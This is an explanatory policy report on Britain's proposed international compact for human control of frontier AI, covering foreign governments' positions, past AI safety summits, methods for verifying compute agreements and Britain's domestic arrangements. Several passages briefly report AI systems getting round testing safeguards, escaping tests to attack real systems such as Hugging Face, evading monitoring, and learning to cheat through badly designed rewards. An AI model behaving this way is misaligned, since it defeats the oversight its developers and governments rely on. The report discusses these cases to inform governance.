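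An enforceable AI agreement would mainly affect the same companies as digital taxes. Burnham could say that it applied equally to every developer, but the administration did not accept the same defence of digital taxes.

Burnham has some goodwill from Trump to draw on. Their meeting on 22 September ran longer than the scheduled 30 minutes. Trump called him "a natural business person" and said relations were better than under the previous prime minister, according to *Trump praises new British PM Andy Burnham* (Lawless, 2026). But Trump also attacked Britain's deal on its Indian Ocean islands the same day.

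Burnham could also use the partnership to try out a small part of the transparency guardrail. British and American officials who defend the same kinds of infrastructure will need to tell each other quickly when an AI system attacks it, whether a criminal directed the system or it escaped from a test. They could arrange to share those reports without creating a new regulator or anything that Trump would have to call global governance.

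## How have China, the European Union and other governments responded?

No foreign government was known to have publicly answered Burnham's call by 6 December. The Reuters report in The Straits Times on 30 November quoted no foreign officials. Politico's analysis, which Enikos summarised on 4 December, presented American reservations and Chinese ambitions as obstacles that Britain still had to deal with. Governments had little to react to because there was no public draft of the compact.

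Most of the governments Burnham needs for an international agreement had already taken a position on the control of AI. Several are closer to his position than the US government is, and Norway and Finland had gone further than he did.

### China

China's foreign ministry is not known to have commented on the call. Its latest known remark on international AI rules came two weeks earlier, on 16 November, when a reporter asked ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about an AI declaration signed by the United States and nine other countries. Mao replied that AI belonged to all humanity and that governments should not divide over it by ideology or form closed, exclusive circles, according to Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). She was talking about an American-led group, but she could make the same objection to a Manchester Compact that Britain agreed with friendly countries before offering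 it to China.

Chinese officials already talk about control of AI much as Burnham does. Guo Jiakun, another spokesperson, said on 15 September that the speed of AI made it more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). The day before, Chinese authorities published version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which classifies the risks of AI and recommends ways to reduce them. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, calls on developers to make sure that AI always remains under human control. That is nearly the same as Burnham's central sentence, which China could therefore sign without changing its position.

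Governments could therefore easily agree on a sentence about human control, but it would achieve little by itself. Guo also said China wanted AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", and Chinese officials have long used "controllable" for technology that the state can supervise and that foreign suppliers cannot cut off. A government could have that supervision and a secure supply and still not know whether a model would try to break out of a test. If Burnham wants China to agree to human control as he means it, negotiators will have to specify what people must be able to notice and stop.

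Chinese officials are less receptive when a warning about AI comes with a warning about China. On 14 September Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He was responding to calls by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to slow down. When he made that call, Amodei also argued that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. A day later, answering a similar question, Guo took the risk of losing control seriously. His two answers are consistent if he was objecting mainly to the rivalry.

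### Which forum does China want?

China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Guo repeated this at a briefing on 28 September, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). All 193 UN member states took part in a dialogue on AI in Geneva in July, and a second session is due in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The second session falls halfway through Britain's G20 presidency, so Chinese diplomats could reasonably suggest that Burnham propose his guardrails there.

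China also has its own institutions to promote. In June Mao listed the 2023 initiative, the annual World AI Conference and the planned World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as China's contributions, according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026). China has just recruited 29 founding members for the new organisation, so it has little reason to let a British compact become the main set of rules. But the G20 suits China better than the G7 or an American-led group, because China is a member and can block any text it dislikes. China might consent to a compact that deferred to the UN and existing institutions.

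Direct talks between the United States and China could make Burnham's offer to be an "honest broker" less useful. The reporter who questioned Guo on 28 September said that the American and Chinese leaders had just agreed to set up a dialogue on AI, including a line of communication for AI emergencies. Guo said China was willing to stay in touch with Washington through such talks. If the two governments used that line to report escaped agents to each other, they would achieve part of the purpose of Burnham's transparency guardrail without Britain, and between the two countries where it matters most. Burnham might then contribute most by extending the arrangement to the rest of the world.

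### Why China's open-weight models complicate agreement

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have published the weights of many of their strongest models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep those of their best models private. A rule that a developer must always be able to stop its model would therefore hurt Chinese companies far more than American ones. It would also limit what China can offer countries that cannot build such models themselves. Mao's statement that AI should not be "owned by major countries" is more credible because Chinese companies give models away. Chinese diplomats could describe a restriction on publishing weights as a way to protect American companies' sales.

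Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of generative AI service to the Chinese public. These checks focus largely on content and apply to services in mainland China, so they don't cover someone in another country who downloads a model's weights and runs a copy.

Negotiators could seek a compromise by requiring an independent assessment only before a company publishes a model above a capability threshold. Choosing the threshold would be hard. If negotiators set it at a level that American companies had already passed with closed models, the next companies to reach it might be Chinese ones with open models, and Beijing would suspect that the threshold had been chosen to restrict them. If they set it much higher, a company could publish a dangerous model before the rule applied.

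The two sides would also have to agree on who does the testing. China is unlikely to let British officials examine an unreleased Chinese model, and the United States would not accept a Chinese laboratory's result without a way to check it. Chinese testers could use a method both sides had agreed on and publish enough detail for others to repeat the tests. If the model's weights were published, foreign testers could check the results on the model itself, but it would then be too late to recall it.

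### The European Union

The European Commission is not known to have replied either. On the day of Burnham's call, an EU envoy warned that Europe had little time left in the AI race, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). The Commission had been trying to combine safety with competitiveness since at least the start of the autumn. On 2 September Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, played down the gap between European and American regulation, according to AFP's *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules* (2026). Two weeks later, Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) questioned whether a pledge by the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to curb the technology was realistic.

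The Commission took a clear position on the principle of human control before Burnham did. Von der Leyen signed the Norwegian and Finnish call on 21 September, and Virkkunen repeated the call's wording in an October remark on human control.

The EU is also the only supporter of the principle with legal power over the developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these developers. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model in the EU, or have the model withdrawn or recalled.

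A developer that breaks the rules or refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The Act places its strictest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs in this group. Developers who publish a model's weights are exempt from some of the paperwork, but not if the model is in this group, so even open models need a risk assessment on the EU market if they are among the most capable. Companies following the Code of Practice must assess risks including loss of control, and the Act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves or train other models.

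A voluntary compact looks weak compared with the European Commission's powers. The Commission could fine a company that turned away its evaluators, which the AISI has no power to do. It can also specify what it wants in a particular case, so a vague principle matters less. In the autumn its AI Office started with the mildest of these powers by sending requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic.

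The Commission's powers under the AI Act depend on access to the European market, so they may not reach models that a company is still testing or uses only in-house. The EU has no obvious way to close this gap by itself, but a compact would cover it if the United States and China promised to supervise such internal use, even loosely.

The EU could be a valuable ally for Burnham, since it holds its own G20 seat and could enforce in its market whatever the compact left to national law. Britain has no vote on the AI Act, but it could use the Act's definitions of an incident or a risky model so that companies would not have to follow two sets of rules. But the Trump administration might then see the compact as European regulation presented as British. The Commission would have good reason to reject a text weak enough for companies to cite as the international standard when asking Brussels to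 relax its own rules.

### The Norwegian and Finnish initiative

On 21 September, the day before Burnham proposed his G20 plan at the United Nations, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a one-page appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). In it they and the other signatories say that AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They then make three requests:

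1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before a model's deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes agreed capability thresholds.

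The signatories ask companies for "mandatory" testing but do not say which law would require it or who would punish a company that skipped it. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) points out that the appeal creates no binding obligation.

According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries initially signed the appeal. They included von der Leyen, Germany's Friedrich Merz, Canada's Mark Carney, Ireland's Micheál Martin and the leaders of Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. France joined on 23 September, and two days later Perspektif counted 26 countries. Von der Leyen's signature does not commit individual EU members, and neither Italy nor Poland was on the list.

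Six of the G20's 19 countries are known to have signed: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. The United States, China, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories therefore have considerable diplomatic influence but little direct power over the leading developers, most of which are in countries that had not signed.

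### Why did Britain not sign?

Britain was not a signatory on 25 September, and there is no known announcement that it has joined since. Burnham faced criticism for this at the time, according to *Burnham*, a report by the Norwegian news agency NTB, but he is not known to have given a reason for staying out.

The third request is a likely explanation for Britain's decision not to sign. The Trump administration had spent that month arguing against new international bodies, and signing a text that proposed one could have ended Burnham's chances in Washington before he had made his own proposal. Staying out also let him present Britain as a broker with no fixed position. But it left him with no formal allies at the start, while two smaller countries had already gathered more than twenty.

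The two plans agree on human control, outside evaluation and the reporting of incidents. They differ most on the forum and the outcome. Støre and Stubb want the UN's members to consider a permanent institution, while Burnham wants the G20 to reach an agreement that countries would carry out themselves. A permanent institution could keep checking after the leaders who founded it had left office, which the G20 would struggle to do. But it would take years to negotiate, and Burnham can at least present a text to the American and Chinese leaders in November 2027.

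Burnham also differs from Støre and Stubb on testing. He asks that outside experts be able to check a developer but does not say when. Støre and Stubb specify a test before deployment, which is clearer but would come too late for an accident during testing, like the one in July. Placing experts inside the laboratories, as Burnham has suggested in spoken remarks, would suit such cases better.

The signatories also promise not to widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, and to give every region access to expertise. Burnham's guardrails include nothing as specific for poorer countries, although he has offered the AISI's help to governments that want it. He could adopt this part of the appeal with little political difficulty, and it might help him win support from India and Brazil.

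On 12 November Narayan and Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They agreed to look for ways British and Norwegian initiatives could reinforce cooperation in international forums and on standards. They also agreed for the AISI to exchange knowledge of advanced AI's risks with its Norwegian counterpart, AI Norway. The statement is not legally binding and came before Burnham announced his guardrails, so it does not show that Norway supports them.

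Norway will also chair Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, the year of Britain's G20 presidency, and Micaelsen has said that frontier AI safety will be its main focus, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Norway is not a G20 member, but Britain can invite guests as president. Finland has been seeking commitments from companies as well. On 9 November it joined other governments, researchers and large AI companies in a declaration in Paris, in which they promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, *Finland’s AI Safety Push*, 2026).

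### Canada, France and the rest of the G20

Carney came closest to making Burnham's argument. On 18 November, 12 days before Burnham's call, he described the lack of global governance of AI as an "enormous risk" at a meeting of APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies, according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026). His concerns were broader than AI escaping control, and included biological threats and dangers to the economy, democracy and human dignity. In June, Canada backed a proposal for an American-led AI coalition, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Carney might well support the Manchester Compact, but he would probably want the United States to be part of it.

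France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and used the June summit to present AI as a subject for the whole world, not only the United States. As far as is known, neither France nor Germany has replied to Burnham, though both had accepted human control and independent evaluation by signing the September appeal.

India, Japan and Brazil have not publicly replied either, and none was among the appeal's first signatories. All three endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI in Paris in February 2025, according to a list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), but Britain declined to sign it. Officials in Delhi or Brasília could fairly ask why Britain wants their signatures on its own text after refusing the last two statements they might have signed together. No response is known from South Korea, the next G20 president after Britain.

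Some of these governments may also be under pressure not to join. In August a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about a letter that the United States planned to send to members of a US-backed AI partnership, telling them they could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives". A spokesperson, Lin Jian, answered that every country had the right to choose its partners, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). The letter was presumably aimed at China's new organisation. But if the United States also counted Britain's Manchester Compact as duplicative, governments might have to choose between the two, and many would choose the American partnership.

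Past signatures are a poor guide to what G20 members would do under that pressure. According to the United States, all of them accepted the Carolina Principles in early September, which TechRepublic described as backing the American push against new AI regulators. Within three weeks, Australia, Canada, France, Germany and Türkiye had signed an appeal to consider a new international institution. The two positions could be compatible, since a body that sets standards and verifies compliance need not have a regulator's power to give orders. These countries may also have endorsed both because neither required them to give anything up.

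| Government | Known position | Date | Direct reply to Burnham by 6 December? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI must be controllable; UN as main channel | 15 September | None known |
| China | Opposes closed, exclusive AI groups | 16 November | None known |
| European Commission | Signed the Norwegian and Finnish appeal | 21 September | None known |
| Norway and Finland | Want independent evaluation and a possible international institution | 21 September | None known |
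| Australia, Germany, South Africa, Türkiye | Signed the appeal | 21 September | None known |
| France | Signed the appeal | 23 September | None known |
| Canada | Signed the appeal; called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" | 21 September and 18 November | None known |
| India, Japan | Had not signed the appeal | 22 September | None known |
| Brazil | Not among the appeal's first signatories | 21 September | None known |

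## Have governments agreed anything like this before, and could they check it?

Most of the governments whose agreement Burnham needs signed a warning about losing control of AI three years before he issued his own. They have since kept several promises on AI safety, mostly the easy ones. None of those agreements gave countries a way to check what the others were doing.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

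In November 2023 Rishi Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and of potentially catastrophic harm. The signatories included the United States, China and every other G20 country except Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Africa.

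The signatories kept their promises to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. A panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published an interim report in May 2024 and a full one in January 2025, and several governments linked their new safety institutes.

On the summit's second day, a smaller group of leaders from ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies to discuss government testing of new models, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not among the countries. Four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had reportedly not given Britain's institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Later that year, the institute tested models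 from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the UK government announced commitments from 16 companies, including China's Zhipu and an institute in the United Arab Emirates. The companies promised, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks by early 2025, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024).

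Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta met that deadline. xAI published only a draft, and several others, including Zhipu, had published nothing comparable. It is much harder to tell whether companies have kept their promise to hold back dangerous models, because each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable and whether it has reduced them enough. In August 2025, 60 British MPs and peers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing a model months before giving full details of its safety testing. Google said it was honouring the commitments, and there was nobody to rule on the dispute.

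In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, and recognised that a model might be able "to evade human oversight", according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). China sent representatives to Seoul but did not sign. The ministers meant to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris, but none emerged there.

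### The nuclear statement, Paris and New Delhi

The closest precedent for Burnham's principle is a statement by only two countries, the US and China. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither government has published a way for the other to check this. There is no sign that either has broken the promise, probably because both would want to keep it anyway, since no leader gains from a machine that can start a nuclear war without his approval.

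The statement also covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the software used to warn a leader of an attack. A president with ten minutes to act on a computer's warning would still be making the decision.

In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The signatories wanted AI to be safe, open and widely available, but set no test for any of these. Britain and the United States declined to sign. The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. Other governments could make the same complaint about a Manchester Compact that leaves "control" undefined.

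A year later, at the summit in New Delhi, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration. China signed, and this time so did the United States, even though Trump's adviser Michael Kratsios had rejected global governance of AI at the same summit. The United States could do both because the declaration relied on voluntary initiatives, such as a shared collection of safety tools, and placed no duty on frontier developers that anyone could check.

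### Which promises did they keep?

Governments and companies mostly kept promises that they could carry out alone, by a known date and in public. Anyone could see whether ministers had met in Seoul or whether Meta had published a framework. These promises also required little sacrifice, since holding a conference or publishing a document does not delay a product.

The shared thresholds failed on almost every count. No government could set them alone, experts still dispute the number the ministers needed, and a low number would have restricted companies in some countries. Testing before release did somewhat better. A company could allow it without waiting for anyone else, but had to give up time and some secrecy, and the testing came late.

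If this pattern holds, the transparency guardrail is the most likely to succeed, provided that negotiators set a deadline and name who receives the reports. The control guardrail is the least likely, because it is most expensive to follow in the cases where it matters, when a company may have to stop a valuable project, and outsiders may never find out that the company should have stopped.

### How could one country know that another is complying?

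In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors have to confirm both that a country is using its declared AI chips as it claims and that it has no others. Most methods help with only one of these tasks. The paper focuses on chips because a large training run needs thousands of them, along with a building and a great deal of electricity, whereas a new idea for training a model can be sent in an email.

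**Declarations with inspection** are the oldest method and are used in nuclear arms control. Each government would list its large data centres, how many chips each one holds and what the chips are used for, and foreign inspectors would visit to check the list. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive. Video inspection is less invasive and nearly as well established.

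Inspecting a declared site can catch a false count but cannot find undeclared sites, and chips look much the same whether they are forecasting the weather or training a frontier model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical checks were not yet feasible, but that more physical access could often replace them. So governments could start sooner if they accepted more intrusive inspections. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes an extreme option, in which rivals switch off their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. This would need little new technology, but the chips' owners would lose all income from them.

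**Tracking advanced chips** would help inspectors find out what a government had left off its list. This is feasible because few companies can make these chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, three companies make the high-speed memory those processors need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre.

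The chips already sold are harder to trace. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think most of the rest are traceable, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, far more than a large training run needs. China also makes its own AI chips, so it would have to admit inspectors to its factories.

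One technique checks where a chip is by timing its replies to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The technique is non-invasive but still new, and it does not show what the chip is doing. Governments could try it first on export controls, which already require them to know where chips end up.

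**Monitoring data centres** can mean looking for hidden ones or watching what known ones do. Satellites are good at finding the largest. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. At a tenth of that scale, the cooling resembles a hospital's or a hotel's. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below. This is a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden site with as many as 100,000 chips if a government tried to conceal it.

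Inside a known data centre, monitors could measure power use, record traffic between chips or count the operations each chip performs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic on the link between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors can check the owner's claims against the recording.

Such devices are hard to make reliable when the owner wants to cheat. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use, but nobody was trying to disguise the training. He assessed 20 hardware methods and found that those a treaty most needs are the least mature. By one estimate he cites, counters built securely into the chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely.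 If companies started now, governments could begin relying on them sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

**Evaluators on site** can examine things that satellites and power meters cannot detect, including a company's unreleased models. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published results for his company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. They included three unreleased models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his article. An inspector who examined only released models would have missed the best of the three, which scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 179.4 for the company's strongest public model.

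Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to having independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic plans to give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. This method is much less ready for use between rival countries. An inspector with enough access to test a secret model may also be able to help steal it, and inspectors cannot report on a laboratory they don't know exists.

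**Protecting whistleblowers** could expose that laboratory, since even a secret data centre needs engineers, suppliers and maintenance staff. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues (2025) also propose interviewing these workers and running sting operations against illegal chip traders. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple enough to set up now, but say how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

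Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, regardless of what the others do. If 500 people know, somebody will almost certainly report it that year, but if only 50 know, the chance is about 40%. The true chance could be much lower, because a government would choose loyal staff and threaten anyone who talked. A foreign inspectorate can promise a witness asylum but cannot easily protect relatives who stay behind.

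Baker and colleagues conclude that governments could eventually combine several of these methods so that each covers for the failures of others. For now, people would have to do most of the checking, because a determined government could probably get round the technical methods.

These methods also check compliance with technical rules, and Burnham's principle is not yet a technical rule. For example, inspectors could establish exactly how many operations a company used to train a model without learning whether anyone could stop the model.

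### Why a limit of 10²⁶ operations would miss most Claude models

Governments could agree that any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must go to independent evaluators. California's law on frontier AI uses the same threshold. But according to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less, including some that advanced the frontier. The agreement would not require Anthropic to submit those models for evaluation.

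The number of chips needed for 10²⁶ operations helps explain why the problem gets worse. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that during a long training run. At that lower rate, one chip would need about 2.9 million days, so finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips.

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer operations, such as using better training data or a more efficient design. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated these gains at about sixfold a year. If that continued, the number of operations needed for a model of fixed ability would fall as follows.

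| Time since the agreement | Operations needed | H100s for a 100-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 megawatts |
| One year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 | 5 megawatts |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 | 0.8 megawatts |

The model is as dangerous in the last row as in the first, but the threshold no longer covers it. After about seven months, the site would also be too small for satellites to find reliably, and newer chips would shrink it further.

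Governments could lower the threshold each year to keep up. Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs in American law, according to 机器之心. David Sacks objects that this would burden smaller developers and that leading models use about 100 times more computing, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure weakens the second objection, because some of those models used less than ten times the proposed limit. The first is more serious, because each reduction adds companies to supervise and sites to find, and makes the sites harder to spot.

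The disclosure alarmed some supporters of an international agreement. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called it "really bad news" for plans that rely on verifying computing power. The user Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest may have used more than 10²⁶. He suggested that one of them used three times as much, and that even with the latest improvements, a company would need about 10²⁶ to match it. His figures are guesses, but his main point is sound. A threshold can still catch the most dangerous models for a while if governments base it on the computing power those models need and expect to change it.

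### What could governments measure instead?

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies agree limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss means a better model. Unlike a count of computing operations, pretraining loss reflects improvements in algorithms, and companies can measure it before later stages of training add new abilities.

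Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, yet scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. GPT-4.5 had a much lower, and so better, loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

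Companies could also make the loss look worse with almost no effect on sales, because customers do not choose a model for its loss. Or they could stay under the limit and do more reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished model, including whether it can evade monitoring. A company that wanted a low score on general ability would have to lie or make its product worse. This argument is weaker for a model the company never sells, though making that model less capable would also make it less useful to the company's own researchers.

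Governments could also measure what companies do with AI. Anthropic has published figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. These figures are more relevant to Burnham's concern about human control than a count of operations is. But Anthropic chose the definitions and supplied the numbers itself.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every use of their chips and that independent auditors check the logs. In their example, a company cuts the share of computing it uses to make models more capable from 66% to 20%, and more than half of its computing then goes to serving customers. They concede that the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat.

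An auditor could use the same logs to verify a waiting period. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested that a company wait some days before using a new model for research on more capable AI, so that people can test it first. The auditor could check when the model started that work. This would be one of the few ways to turn "humans must always retain control" into a rule that an outsider could catch a company breaking.

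### Is an agreement worth having if nobody can check it?

Public promises can lead to laws by changing what people expect. After Seoul, it was normal for a leading developer to publish a safety framework, and California and the EU now require large developers to have one. Lawmakers might have acted anyway, but it was easier to demand something that companies already did. Promises also give people a standard to hold a company to, as the 60 British parliamentarians did with Google. An engineer at a lab can cite one when a manager wants to skip a test.

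The case against unverified promises is that they mainly restrain people who would have behaved well anyway. A company in a country with a free press and independent courts runs a real risk if it breaks its word, while a secret state laboratory runs very little. Baker and colleagues warn that if only one country complies, it could put itself at a disadvantage and do little to reduce the danger.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 supports arguments both for and against agreements that can't be checked. It had no inspection system, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly expanded a weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. The United States had already ended its own programme. Yet the convention is still in force, and no government today openly claims a right to such weapons.

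A promise needs less checking if a country benefits from keeping it even when others cheat. Xi and Biden could trust each other on nuclear decisions for that reason, and the same applies to some of what Burnham wants. Britain or China would benefit from monitoring its own laboratories' tests and being able to halt them, whatever other countries did, because an escaped system would probably harm the country it came from first. Governments could promise this in Manchester without waiting for better ways to check.

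A promise to delay is different because it raises the American worry that a rival will sign and then secretly carry on. Before agreeing to such a promise, governments will probably want evaluators inside each other's laboratories, or something equally intrusive.

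## Does Britain apply the principle at home?

Britain applies the principle of human control through research and spending, and hardly at all through law. The government employs some of the world's best testers of frontier AI, but no Act of Parliament gives them the right to examine a developer's model, and no minister has a specific power to halt a dangerous test.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim in softer terms. More than two years later, and now under a different prime minister, the government has not introduced a bill to create those rules.

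### What does Britain have in place?

The AISI does more than any other British body to study whether people can control AI. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, put its technical staff at over a hundred. In October they were testing the latest generation of models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

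Developers cooperate with these tests by choice. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. If the institute found that a model evades its overseers and told the company, the company could still put the model on sale.

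Burnham's new cabinet committee on AI affects control only indirectly. A cabinet committee is a group of ministers whose decisions bind the rest of the government, so it can settle disputes between departments but cannot give orders to companies. Departments do need coordinating. In July the new government disbanded the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the AISI, and faced an urgent question about it in the House of Lords (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). Narayan now works across the Cabinet Office and the business department. The Prime Minister's Office has asked the committee both to unlock AI's opportunities and to manage AI safely, and ministers will sometimes have to choose between the two.

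The £500 million that Burnham cited from the October Budget covers more than human control of AI. The table combines figures from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) and Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*.

| Budget item | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Control and misuse: testing models, developing standards |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Control: detecting and responding to AI outside its intended controls |
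| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Cyber-defence |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Cyber-defence |
| Security of hospitals, schools and councils | £24 million | Cyber-defence |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Defence against biological threats |

These items total £479 million, so they probably account for most of Burnham's figure. About a third of the money goes to the two bodies that deal with control, and some of the AISI's share will pay for research on misuse. The new security unit could be very useful if agents like those that attacked Hugging Face reached British networks, but it would be responding after the agents had escaped.

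OpenAI and Anthropic will also support the biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for their models. This is a sensible use of their technology, but it gives ministers another reason to stay on good terms with companies they may need to confront. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, raised a related concern about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, in a letter published by the House of Commons. Clifford had taken a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked how the government was managing it.

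The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is mainly about defending against cyber attacks. It would require organisations such as energy and water suppliers to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would impose tougher fines on those that neglect their security. It does not yet cover government services, even though the hearing on 30 November opened with discussion of an attack on a government department. Ministers have promised an amendment, but it would commit them only to reviewing whether to include these services.

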